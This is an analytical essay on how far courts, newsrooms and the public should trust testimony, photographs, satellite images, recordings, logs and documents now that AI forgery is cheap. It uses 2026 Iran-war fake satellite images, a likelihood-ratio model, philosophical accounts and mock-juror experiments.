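# Trust in Different Kinds of Evidence and the Effect of AI Forgery

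## Kinds of evidence and the ways they can mislead

Courts, newsrooms, banks and private citizens all have to decide what to believe about events they did not witness. They usually trust a satellite image, a machine log or a stamped document more than someone's word, partly because such records have been hard to fake. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, sound or text on request, has made some of them much easier to fake. An early example came from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in late February 2026.

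On February 28, as news outlets reported missile and drone strikes around a US naval base in Bahrain, a pair of satellite pictures appeared on social media, one showing the base intact and the other showing a white dome and the buildings around it in ruins. The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted such a pair, describing it as an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026). The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth capture from February 2025, and the "after" picture was an AI-altered copy of it. Schenk (2026), in *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain*, overlaid the two pictures and found new structures on a roof that had been nearly flat, while the parked vehicles had not moved. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage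 of US-Iran war floods social media*, ran the altered picture through Google's detection tool, which found the invisible watermark that Google's image generators add to their output.

Real satellite images then showed damage to the base, including the dome, though the details differed from those in the fake. An Associated Press investigation, carried in Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), found that strikes destroyed the protective enclosures around the radar there within the first two days of the war. The picture was fake and its caption named the wrong country, but viewers who concluded that Iran had hit an American radar site in the Gulf were right about that.

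### Six kinds of evidence

An evidence modality is a kind of evidence, defined by how someone makes and presents it. People's credence in a claim, meaning their degree of belief in it between 0 and 1, depends in part on the modality of the evidence for it. Lawyers already sort evidence in roughly this way. The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence*, written for practitioners before the international criminal courts, treat videos, photographs, aerial and satellite images, intercepted communications, call records and audio recordings separately because each has its own technical and legal peculiarities. In *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence*, Karnavas describes a coarser division between data that machines produce by themselves and material that ordinary citizens record. Satellite images are machine-produced, like network logs and GPS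 positions, but they deserve separate treatment because people judge images by eye and hardly anyone judges logs that way.

Testimony is a person's account of what they saw, heard or knows. Until someone writes it down, it exists only in the witness's memory. A witness can lie without any equipment, but the story has to stay consistent under questioning. Forging testimony in someone else's name is harder. It used to require an impostor or a false signature, but it can now be done with a generated video. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, mentions a California court that rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and imposed sanctions for submitting it.

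Anyone with a phone can take photographs, and copies are stored on phones, on platforms and in news agencies' archives. A forger has to imitate how a lens captures light and get the place right, including the signs and rooflines that a local person could check.

Video and voice recordings come from phones, security cameras and broadcasters, and intercepted calls come from police and intelligence services. Whoever made the recording usually has the original. A forger must keep the face or voice consistent throughout. The legal threshold for identifying a voice is low. Under the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), a witness who has heard a speaker's voice before, even over a telephone, may identify it.

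Satellite images come from far fewer sources. Companies or institutions usually control them, as NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) explains, and keep the originals. A forger has to imitate a view from hundreds of miles up of a place that other satellites also photograph, but can start with a real picture from a free mapping service.

Sensor logs and other machine records are entries a device writes as it works, such as the calls a phone network handled, the positions a GPS unit reported, or the connections a server accepted. The device's operator holds them, and is often a company with no stake in the dispute. A forger has almost nothing visual to imitate, and the hard part is making invented entries agree with entries that other people hold, such as a second phone company's record of the same call.

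An official document comes from an office with the authority to issue it, and the office normally keeps a copy or an entry in a register. To fool a reader, a forger has to imitate the letterhead, seal, signature and official wording, and also tamper with the office's records in case the reader telephones to check.

### Fabrication, alteration, false captions and honest error

The plainest way for any of these to mislead is outright fabrication, where the thing shown never existed. In March 2026, a clip circulated on X that was said to show Iran destroying the US fleet in Bahrain, filmed by fleeing American soldiers. Malashenko (2026), in *FAKE Video Purported To Show Real-Life 'Moment Iran Destroyed U.S. Navy Fleet'*, traced it to an account that had disclosed it was AI-generated. Full Fact, in *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, found that an aerial image supposedly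 showing a burning American base in Kuwait matched no American base in that country.

Alteration changes part of a genuine item. The Bahrain picture is one example. Another, from the barristers' magazine Counsel, is a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody slowed down to make her seem drunk, which required no AI. An altered picture can be more dangerous than an invented one because everything around the edit is real. According to *EviDet* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made images, tampering is harder to detect because it draws on the credibility of the actual scene.

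A false caption can mislead people even when nobody has altered the item. One commentator posted a burning building as "CIA headquarters in Dubai", but Summers identified it as a block of flats that was on fire in the neighboring city of Sharjah in 2015. Another user presented a February 2025 funeral procession in Beirut as the funeral of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Full Fact (2026) lists footage of a Russian attack on Kyiv that users shared as an Iranian drone strike on Bahrain. The trick works equally well with other evidence, such as a real invoice for a different job or a real phone record from a different day.

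Instruments can mislead even when no one intends to deceive. A computer whose clock is an hour slow will put the wrong time on everything it saves. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, therefore advises investigators to synchronize their clocks with a time server before they capture material online. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can support a machine's output with evidence that the process behind it gives accurate results. The drafters of that provision had X-rays and computers in mind. Testimony can also be wrong without deceit, as when a sincere witness misremembers.

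### What an image generator does

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Their developers take a huge number of pictures with descriptions, add random noise to each picture in small steps until nothing is recognizable, and train a network to undo the steps. When a user types a request, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a picture that fits the request. The result looks like a photograph because the network learned from photographs, but no camera recorded the scene.

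In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image generators available on October 1, 2026. According to their developers, these systems can write legible text in several languages, and some search the web for reference material, so they can correctly draw a real landmark or company logo in an invented scene. Many can also edit real photographs and scans. The user uploads an image and describes a change, and the model redraws that part while keeping the surroundings largely as they were. If the result has a visible flaw, the user can ask again. Chinese reporters who tested this in April 2026 replaced the portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents.

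Some image models let a user supply a set of reference pictures (up to fourteen for Google's Nano Banana Pro) and get the same person or document template across a series of invented scenes. To a hurried reader, such a series looks like several sources that agree. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, are also free to download and run on the user's own hardware, where no company filters the requests or the pictures.

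AI has reduced the effort of fabrication more than that of the other three failures. A false caption has always taken one sentence to write, and an honest error takes no deliberate effort. Alteration used to take editing skill and some hours, but people managed it well before these tools existed. DW recalls that Russia put out faked satellite imagery in 2014 over the Malaysian airliner shot down that year. A convincing picture of an event that never happened used to require a set, actors or a visual-effects artist, and now requires a typed description. AI saves a lot of work in faking photographs, video, voices and the look of documents, but little in faking a sensor log, because typing false entries into a text file was always easy.

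Old or out-of-context footage still misleads people more often than the kinds of images and video that AI has made easiest to forge. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) sorted a May 2026 sample of 379 claims that 32 fact-checking organizations had examined. Of these, 130 involved old or out-of-context footage, 60 involved AI-generated images or video, including deepfakes, and 12 involved other manipulated images or video. Among the 94 claims that involved AI in any way, 54 used full generation and only 7 used AI to edit part of a picture. These figures are uncertain because an AI model did the sorting and the sample favors English. The 7 is probably too low, since good alterations that nobody notices never reach a fact-checker.

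European counts look similar. The European Digital Media Observatory (2026) classed 211 of 1,253 fact-checking articles in February 2026, about 17%, as concerning content made or manipulated with AI. In June the count was 210 of 1,361, or 15%. The observatory attributed the rise from May to June mainly to a craze for AI-made World Cup fan videos, so these percentages are only a rough guide to forged evidence.

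### Authentic, true and trusted

Authentication means showing that an item is what its presenter says it is. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence defines the requirement in nearly those words. Crushendo's *FRE 901 Authentication, Identification*, a study aid for law students, presents the rule's text as current in November 2026.

Whether evidence is authentic depends largely on what the party presenting it claims it is. The Kyiv footage is authentic if a party offers it as video of an attack on Kyiv, but not if the party offers it as video of Bahrain. Careful authentication can therefore catch a false caption as well as a fabrication or an alteration. It does much less to catch errors and lies in the content. A genuine letter can be full of falsehoods, and a genuine newspaper can carry an invented story. The drafters of the federal rules noted that proving a newspaper genuine may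 leave open who is responsible for the items in it. The provision on machine processes is a partial exception, because it requires the party to show that the process is accurate.

Courts decide whether to admit an item separately from how much weight to give it. According to the Leiden Guidelines, the International Criminal Court treats authentication as one aspect of reliability, and admitting an item does not affect the weight the judges finally give it. In Canada, a party must show that a digital document is what it is "purported to be". This test is not demanding, and the International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* stresses that the judge or jury still has to assess reliability and weight afterwards.

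Technical proofs of origin have the same limit. A hash value is a short code computed from a file's contents. Under the Berkeley Protocol, investigators record one when they collect a file so that they can later show it has not changed. But if the file was already fake when they collected it, the hash will still match. Digital signatures, which tie a file to the holder of a key, don't solve this problem either. Wu and colleagues describe a video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, that its publisher had correctly labeled as AI-generated. The authorities still detained the publisher because the label did not correct the false claim that a bridge had collapsed.

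Trust needs a similar division between how much people believe a satellite image, which experiments can measure, and how much they should believe it. The second depends on how much more likely such an image would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Actual and warranted trust can differ without anyone noticing. Brady Africk, an analyst of publicly available intelligence, told DW that many people assume satellite images are hard to forge because they are complex to capture, but that "there's no such link". Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that satellite imagery had been "kind of a safe bet" because it was hard to fake.

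Both can be right, because the protection Godin relied on came largely from the few companies and institutions that control the cameras. It covers an image that an investigator gets from one of them, but it never covered a screenshot on X that merely looks like such an image. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that people can no longer tell from appearance whether a scene was captured, synthesized or altered, so trust has to rest on evidence of a file's history.

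Legal rules can preserve trust after the reason for it has weakened. The federal rules, enacted in 1975, admit a public document with an official seal and signature without further proof of authenticity. The drafters' practical reason was that "forgery is a crime and detection is fairly easy and certain". Forgery is still a crime, but the claim about detection was a judgment about the forgers and inspectors of the day. The rule stays in force even if that judgment stops being true, although the opposing party can still dispute the document. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier raise the same problem for the system as a whole, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The rules leave authenticity to judges, jurors and cross-examining lawyers, and so depend on their ability to tell genuine media from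 synthetic media well enough for the process to work.

People can also trust evidence too little. Godin expects governments to dismiss real satellite images as fakes more often now that people know fakes exist, and viewers who believe those governments will doubt sound evidence.

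## Why records that are hard to fake carry more weight

An editor hears that a warehouse burned down, and then someone sends her a photograph of it in flames. How much the photograph should raise her confidence that the fire happened depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance she would receive it if the warehouse had burned down divided by the chance she would receive it if the warehouse had not.

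### Deriving the ratio

Let g be the chance that, if the warehouse burned, a genuine photograph exists and someone shows it to her. A busy street raises g, and a witness who keeps the picture private lowers it. Let f be the forgery rate, the chance that someone would present a convincing fake when no genuine photograph exists. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the believability of a false image depends on more than technical quality, so a crude fake counts towards f if this editor would accept it.

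If the warehouse burned, a photograph can reach her in two ways. A genuine one arrives, with probability g, or none does and somebody fakes one, with probability (1 − g) × f. If the warehouse did not burn, any photograph of the fire is a fake, and the probability is simply f. Therefore

likelihood ratio = (g + (1 − g) × f) / f = g/f + (1 − g)

To turn the ratio into a credence, the editor needs a prior, her credence before the photograph arrived. Suppose rumors like this one are true one time in five, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. She multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio and converts the result into a probability. With g = 0.5 and f = 0.001, the ratio is about 500, the new odds are about 125 to 1, and her credence should be 99%. If f rises to 0.05, the ratio is 10.5, the odds are about 2.6 to 1, and her credence should be 72%. The photograph is the same in both cases and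 may well be genuine, but in the second case she would more often receive one like it without any fire.

The table holds g at 0.5 and the prior at 1 in 5. Its last two columns add another photograph. This photograph exists and reaches her whenever the original does, and a forger would have to fake it separately.

| Forgery rate (f) | Ratio, one photograph | Credence | Ratio, two photographs forged independently | Credence |
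|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 99% | 500,000 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 93% | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 72% | 200 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 43% | 13 | 76% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |

When forgery is rare, the ratio is close to g/f, so making fakes ten times as common removes about nine tenths of the photograph's weight. When a fake is certain to turn up, the ratio is 1 and the photograph should not change her belief. More cameras raise g, which raises the ratio. At f = 0.05, raising g from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the ratio from 2.9 to 18.1. The spread of phones has therefore been adding to the weight of photographs while easier forgery has been reducing it.

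The same reasoning applies when no photograph arrives. The chance of that is (1 − g) × (1 − f) if the warehouse burned and 1 − f if it did not. The forgery rate f cancels out, so the editor should multiply her odds by 1 − g. Her credence falls from 20% to 11% if g = 0.5, and to about 2% if g = 0.9.

People argue this way without any algebra. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) recalls that in 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the hundred or more cameras and reporters present had captured the incident. That was a good argument, because g was high. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos were an even better argument, because nobody in 2016 thought anyone could fake matching footage overnight to fit a new dispute.

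### One forger, two records

The figure of 200 for two photographs at f = 0.05 comes from multiplying 0.05 by 0.05, which is valid only if faking one photograph makes a fake of the other no more likely. If one forger always supplies both, a fake pair turns up 5% of the time, as often as a single fake did, so the ratio is still 10.5 and the second photograph gives the editor no extra evidence.

Partial dependence weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose a forger who fakes one photograph also makes a matching one in one case out of ten, and in the other nine a second fake can only turn up independently. The chance of a fake pair rises from 0.0025 to 0.00725, and the ratio drops from 200 to about 69. Image models that work from reference pictures raise the chance that a forger will make a matching fake. It therefore makes sense to ask whether one person could have made all the records before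 counting them.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation uses the same f whether or not the event took place, but forgers have motives and don't work at random. Rini imagines a recording of Trump colluding with Russian agents that appears late in an election campaign. Rini does not like Trump but would still doubt the recording, because many people would want to make it whether or not it was true. The relevant f is therefore specific to the claim, the person and the moment, and an average over all recordings can be badly wrong for a given one.

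A motive to forge can even make a record count against the claim it is meant to support. Hardly anyone who bought a coffee has a notarized receipt for it. If one honest buyer in 1,000 has such a receipt, one cheat in 100 would forge one, and honest buyers never forge, then the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and producing the receipt should cut the odds that the claim is true tenfold. Some forgers do not need to convince anyone, and the likelihood ratio does not measure the harm they do. In January 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, expecting that everyone would know it was fake and that it would ruin him anyway.

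When more depends on a claim, people have more reason to fake evidence for it, which raises f. The stakes also determine how much credence is enough to act on. If acting on a false claim does nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one, a person should act only when their credence is above 90%. In the editor's case, 99% is enough but 72% is not, so a change that sounds moderate reverses the decision.

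Selective presentation is a bigger gap in the formula, which treats every genuine record as a true guide. A party can choose which genuine records to show, where to crop them and what to write underneath. Suppose that when there was no fire, there is a 2% chance that someone sends the editor a real photograph of a different fire. Misleading photographs then arrive at a rate of about f + 0.02. At f = 0.001 her credence is 86% instead of 99%, and at f = 0.05 it is 66% instead of 72%. The rise in forgery now lowers her credence by 20 points instead of 27, and it cuts the ratio about threefold (from 24 to 7.6) instead of nearly fiftyfold. Where old footage with false captions is already common, as in the fact-checkers' counts from 2026, a rise in forgery weakens photographs less than the simple formula implies, because they were already weaker evidence.

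Even a record that nobody has faked or mislabeled can lack a crucial part. Abraham Zapruder's film of the Kennedy assassination helped investigators sort out conflicting eyewitness accounts. Rini relates a theory by the journalist Max Holland that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, and that the Warren Commission went wrong by assuming the film covered the whole attack.

### Photographs that depend on the scene

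The formula assumes that a genuine photograph shows what happened. Philosophers of photography have tried to explain why photographs do this in a way that drawings do not.

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, pointed to the mundane details that photographs routinely capture, such as stray chickens and dirty dishes. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* reconstructs the explanation in two parts. First, a photograph depends on its scene, so if your ancestor had been smiling instead of frowning, the picture would have looked different. Second, this dependence does not rely on anybody's beliefs or intentions. A good portrait also changes with the sitter's expression, but only because the painter noticed it and chose to paint it. Walton concluded that we literally see our dead relatives in photographs of them, a claim that few later writers have accepted in full.

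Cavedon-Taylor (2013), in *Photographically based knowledge*, argues that photographs give perceptual knowledge, the kind we get by looking, while handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge, the kind we get from being told. Rini offers an example. Leo von Klenze's painting of a temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, looked wrong to Rini, who had been to the site. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view and that no real viewpoint matches it. Rini believed the photograph over the painting because the painter's taste had shaped how the temple looked in the painting.

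In *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor quotes the philosopher Richard Moran, who points out that a photograph of events in a park keeps all its value as evidence even if we learn that the photographer never meant it as a true record. With speech, we lose our reason to believe a claim if we learn that the speaker was not seriously asserting it.

This explains why the genuine records counted under g are valuable, but it has much less to do with f. Walton's condition is about how a picture was made, which the editor cannot tell by looking at it. The philosopher Catharine Abell notes that a forger can also break the dependence in an ordinary photograph by painting over part of it. An image generator's output depends on a typed request, and so on what somebody wanted to show. By Walton's standard, that makes it much closer to a painting than to a photograph.

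*Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a reply to Cavedon-Taylor, argues that photographs are valuable both because they carry information and because people can usually recognize that they do. AI image generators make that recognition harder. A real photograph of the burning warehouse still depends on the fire exactly as it would have in 1984, but the editor has lost an easy way to tell that it is real.

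Cavedon-Taylor also argues that people believe what they see in a photograph by default, and hold back only if they have a reason to. This habit amounts to treating f as close to zero. That was a sensible shortcut while forging took skill and time, and it still is for many photographs. But someone who keeps the habit as f rises will be too confident, even about genuine pictures.

### Recordings as a check on testimony

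Rini calls recordings an epistemic backstop for everything else people say, and describes two ways in which they work. In the first, acute correction, a recording overturns a false account. For months in 1974, President Richard Nixon and his aides denied that he had known in advance of the Watergate cover-up. Nixon resigned within weeks of the release of a June 1972 tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 the Japanese finance official Junichi Fukuda denied harassing a reporter, but she had recorded the conversation on her phone, and he soon had to resign.

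The formula shows how much this depends on a low forgery rate. Suppose that after a firm denial the public thinks an accusation is 5% likely to be true. A tape with a ratio of 500 raises that to 96%, and the denial is no longer credible. A tape with a ratio of 10.5 raises it only to 36%, so a fair-minded listener should still think the official is probably innocent.

Rini thinks the other effect, passive regulation, matters more. People who know that someone may have filmed an event take more care to describe it truthfully, whatever their character. In May 2017, Trump hinted that there might be tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. The press and Comey called for their release, and a month later Trump admitted to having none. Many observers thought the episode supported Comey, because he had kept to his story knowing that a tape might exist.

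The formula leaves out this kind of deterrence because it doesn't account for a witness's choices, but a small extension can include it. Suppose a witness gains 1 unit if a lie stands and loses 4 if a recording exposes it. Lying is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is under 20%. If recordings exist half the time and everyone believes them, that chance is 50% and the witness tells the truth. If the public comes to accept only 30% of recordings, the chance falls to 15% and the witness lies. So as fakes spread, witnesses can stop telling the truth rather suddenly, even though the weight of a recording declines smoothly. This is the best argument for Rini's fear of an "epistemic maelstrom", and it holds even if no particular fake fools anyone.

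Rini raises the objection that people have known for decades that photographs can mislead and have coped. They have coped partly because they could check photographs against video. When a photograph from a 2019 rally appeared to show Joe Biden, the former vice president, nibbling his wife's finger, a journalist looked for a video of the same moment. In the formula, a photograph with a forgery rate of 0.05 and an independent video with a rate of 0.001 give a joint ratio of about 10,000. If the video's rate also rises to 0.05, the ratio falls to 200. Easier video forgery therefore weakens evidence from photographs that were already easy to fake.

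Rini's account goes wrong, I think the formula shows, in requiring that the backstop be perceptual.

Rini fears that fakes will reduce recordings to one more kind of testimony, and that testimony cannot keep other testimony honest. But the ratio of 200 earlier came from independence, and two strangers who could not have conferred are as independent as two cameras. Rini could reply that if recordings are what keep strangers honest, both strangers' honesty depends on them, and both would make errors more often if recordings stopped having that effect.

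The evidence so far counts against predictions that deepfakes would cause electoral chaos. *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) finds no sign that deepfakes had changed an election result, although cloned voices were already good enough to defraud companies. It argues that politics already contains so much spin and lying that fakes can hardly make it worse. This evidence is less relevant to passive regulation, which concerns how carefully people speak about events that someone may have filmed.

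### Fakes as a loss of information

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, has the account closest to the formula. In his account, videos carry less information when fakes are cheap. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports, as background to his work, that people trust video partly because faking it was slow and expensive. Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) takes its definition of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more probable when that thing is true than when it is false. This is the same as a likelihood ratio above 1, and a higher ratio means more information.

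Cavedon-Taylor reports Fallis's analogy of the coral snake, whose red, yellow and black bands warn that it is venomous. Harmless king snakes imitate the bands. Seeing the bands multiplies the odds that a snake is venomous by 50 if 2% of harmless snakes have them, but by only 10 if 10% do, even though the coral snakes are the same in both cases. Similarly, a genuine video carries less information because other people make fakes. Viewers may then refuse to believe it, and those who do believe it have less justification than before.

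Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argues that the threat could still be negligible. The formula allows for that. If f doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the record loses half its weight, but the editor's credence only falls from 99.9% to 99.8%. Fallis is right about the direction of the change, but its size depends on where f started and how much it changed, and philosophical argument can't settle either.

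Some philosophers doubt that probability is the right measure. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* discusses Duncan Pritchard's view that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. On this view, someone holding a lottery ticket can be almost certain that it will lose and still not know it, because only a small change in events would make it win. Likewise, if somebody could easily have faked a video, a viewer might not gain knowledge from it, even if a fake was very improbable. *Real Fakes* also argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge without affecting true belief. For an editor deciding whether to print, probability is still more useful, since it can be weighed against the consequences of error.

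### Trust in the people behind the record

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that anyone who learns from a recording relies on the people who make, process and distribute recordings, and on the norms that govern their work, so a recording is not a private window on the world. The philosopher Dominic Lopes had earlier made the same point about digital photography, which made manipulation easy without destroying trust. Newsrooms and forensic laboratories regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

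Photographs were faked long before deepfakes. After the Paris Commune of 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of its supposed crimes that put Communards' heads on actors' bodies, and labeled them with names and dates. American newspapers doctored pictures freely until photographers built a professional identity around not doing so. Habgood-Coote concludes that deepfakes lower the standing of video by degrees, because people were already breaking the norms, and that anyone who calls deepfakes a catastrophe should also be skeptical about most of the history of photography.

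The formula also makes the difference a matter of degree, since it contains no point at which a recording turns from perception into hearsay. The social account explains why f can differ between two identical pictures, which Walton's and Fallis's accounts do not. A forger needs the means, a motive and the willingness to risk being caught. AI has supplied the means, and norms deter only people with a job or a reputation to lose. If the editor's photograph comes from an agency photographer whose employer would dismiss them for faking it, f might be 0.001. If it comes from an account opened last week, f may be higher than 0.05.

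The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because readers could live with doctored photographs without judging them well. Habgood-Coote mentions a historian in the 1930s who still took Appert's montages for real photographs of staged scenes. Habgood-Coote also relied on the poor quality of the deepfakes of 2022 and on the skill it took to make good ones. The generators of October 2026 make good deepfakes with little skill from the user, so trust in records now has to depend on norms instead of on the difficulty of faking them.

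### Logs and documents

A machine log fits Walton's condition very well. A phone network records a call without anyone believing or intending anything about it, and no photographer chooses the angle. But someone can easily type false entries, so mechanical dependence on the world does not make a record hard to fake. Cavedon-Taylor's perceptual account does not extend to logs, because a reader cannot see a call in a call record and has to infer it from beliefs about how the network works.

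Documents don't meet Walton's condition. An entry in a birth register depends on what a parent told the registrar and what the registrar wrote down, so it is officially recorded testimony. Yet people often use registers to correct other testimony, and someone who knows that the bank keeps statements has a reason to be truthful about a payment. Documents therefore serve both of Rini's functions, so a backstop need not be perceptual.

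Fallis's account covers every kind of evidence because it needs only two probabilities, but it doesn't explain why those probabilities differ from one kind to the next. Of the accounts that do explain this, Habgood-Coote's covers the most kinds. It draws on Sandy Goldberg's argument that anyone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, operate and maintain it. The same is true of a server log. The account also covers some handmade records, such as archaeologists' drawings of artifacts, which are reliable because the profession has rules for making them. An office that issues certificates is a similar case.

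The social account also shows that records can depend on each other even when nobody has forged them. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up photographic film to render white skin accurately, and it misrepresented darker skin. Two honest photographers using this film to photograph a dark-skinned person would have produced pictures that agreed but were both wrong. Similarly, if two servers take the time from the same faulty clock, their matching timestamps are no better evidence of when something happened than one timestamp.

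The main difference between logs or registers and photographs is how strongly a missing record counts against a claim. A phone network records nearly every call, so g, the chance that the log shows a call that took place, might be 0.99. A missing entry should then cut the editor's credence that a call took place from 20% to about a quarter of one percent. A missing photograph of a warehouse fire could not lower the editor's credence in the fire that much. The inference assumes that nobody removed the entry. If someone with access would have deleted it half the time, g falls to about 0.5 and the credence falls only to 11%. For a log, the chance of a deletion can therefore matter as much as the chance of a forged entry.

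## What experiments show about the weight people give each kind of evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much weight a record should get. To find out how much weight people give it, researchers present the same claim with different evidence and compare how strongly people believe the claim. Psychologists and lawyers have mostly done this with mock jurors, volunteers who judge an invented criminal case. Media researchers have done it with video, audio and text.

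### Mock jurors

*Modelling the effects of crime type and evidence on judgments about guilt* (Pearson, Law and colleagues, 2018) used a technique that companies use to learn which product features customers value. The researchers wrote 33 short crime scenarios and attached a random mix of evidence to each, so two people could read about the same robbery with different evidence against the accused. About 600 American adults, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, rated the strength of each case from 0 to 100. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each piece of evidence added to the rating.

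| What participants learned | Points added (approximate) |
|---|---|
| DNA linking the accused to the crime | 30 |
| Other physical evidence, such as fingerprints or fibers | 30 |
| An eyewitness identification | 20 |
| The accusation and a description of the crime, with no evidence | 20 |
| An earlier conviction for a related crime | 10 |
| An earlier conviction for an unrelated crime | 5 |

Participants gave DNA and the other physical evidence about the same weight, although scientific reviews have found much stronger support for DNA matching than for fingerprint comparison. The researchers also tested 52 law students, 40 practicing lawyers and judges, and 26 prosecutors. These groups ranked the evidence in the same order and gave each item somewhat more weight, but the bare accusation added roughly nothing to their ratings.

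Ratings on this scale can be roughly converted to likelihood ratios if we assume that each rating is the participant's credence in guilt. The accusation puts that credence at 20%. DNA evidence raises it from 20% to 50%, which multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, and an eyewitness raises it from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. These figures are crude because participants were rating the strength of a case and saw no error rates, but they are far below the likelihood ratio of a million that forensic experts sometimes quote for a DNA match.

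Each participant judged many cases in a row from brief statements of the evidence, with no cross-examination, so the results are a poor guide to real verdicts. They are a better guide to what people think of each kind of evidence in general, because participants knew nothing about the particular laboratory or witness and had to rely on what they already believed.

*Prior beliefs about the evidentiary weight of crime scene data* reports a similar result. It used a Bayesian model to infer how much weight people gave each item of evidence from their guilt ratings. People gave similar weight even to flimsy types of evidence.

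### The same statistics, different evidence

In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) told 541 American participants how strong the evidence was in a criminal case. A woman had been attacked in her home and could not identify the man. The suspect had a seemingly credible alibi. The police laboratory compared either DNA or a shoeprint from the scene. When first told that the test was inconclusive, 3.6% of participants would have convicted.

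Participants learned that the suspect's DNA or shoe was consistent with the trace. Some were told that one random person or pair of shoes in 100 would match, and others were told one in a million. The rest got the same information as a likelihood ratio or as a phrase such as "moderate support". When the statistics were identical, 24.1% convicted on DNA and 9.9% on a shoeprint.

About half of the participants rated their belief in guilt on a scale where each step multiplied the odds by about ten. On average, DNA raised their ratings by 2.1 steps, multiplying the odds by about 140, and a shoeprint raised them by 0.9 steps, multiplying the odds by about 9. The stronger statistics were 10,000 times as strong as the weaker ones but had only about 13 times the effect.

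Giving the DNA match far less weight than the expert's figure implied may not have been a serious error. Under cross-examination, the expert admitted that a laboratory error or planted evidence could also incriminate an innocent man, and that the statistics left out both possibilities. Someone who thinks an innocent man in such a case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being framed should multiply the odds of guilt by no more than about 1,000 after a match, even if the expert's figure is a million.

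Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely a coincidental match, a laboratory error and a frame-up were. A Bayesian model based on the participants' answers predicted the weight they gave to DNA evidence. Planting DNA to frame someone is a kind of forgery, so this result suggests that people allow for the forgery rate without knowing the term. But the model combined all three risks, so the result does not show how much the fear of a frame-up alone reduced that weight.

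Under the same model, participants should have given shoeprints more weight than they did, so their fears of error and planting cannot explain why they trusted shoeprints so much less than DNA. Thompson and Newman had expected a gap because DNA has enormous credibility and shoeprint comparison is less well known. Verdicts in shoeprint cases varied with the strength of the evidence only when the expert gave it as the chance of a random match.

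The US National Institute of Justice describes an experiment by a researcher named Schweitzer that suggests the same thing. Juror-eligible adults watched a filmed trial in which an expert presented either fingerprint or bite mark evidence. When the expert conceded that an error was possible, participants gave the bite marks less weight but found the fingerprint evidence more credible, probably because people who already trust a method take the concession as a sign of honesty.

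### Witnesses and confessions

In two older studies with 90 participants, Shaw (2001) found that eyewitness and physical evidence both influenced verdicts in a fictional murder case. Pearson and colleagues used a much larger sample and many more cases, so their work is better evidence that people give eyewitness testimony less weight than physical evidence.

Jurors who distrust eyewitnesses in general can still believe a particular witness who sounds confident. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, Garrett, Liu and colleagues showed videos of testimony to 1,684 Americans chosen to resemble the national population, varying seven features of the testimony and its circumstances. Participants gave the most weight to how confident the witness sounded, although other features are better indicators of whether an identification is accurate.

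People give great weight to confessions, a form of testimony. *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors' Perceptions* describes research in which participants compared several types of evidence and found only DNA more persuasive than a suspect's confession. In 2008, Lieberman and colleagues also found that most mock jurors rated DNA the most accurate and persuasive item on a long list that included video footage, confessions and eyewitnesses. In both cases, participants gave opinions about evidence in the abstract and did not have to reach a verdict.

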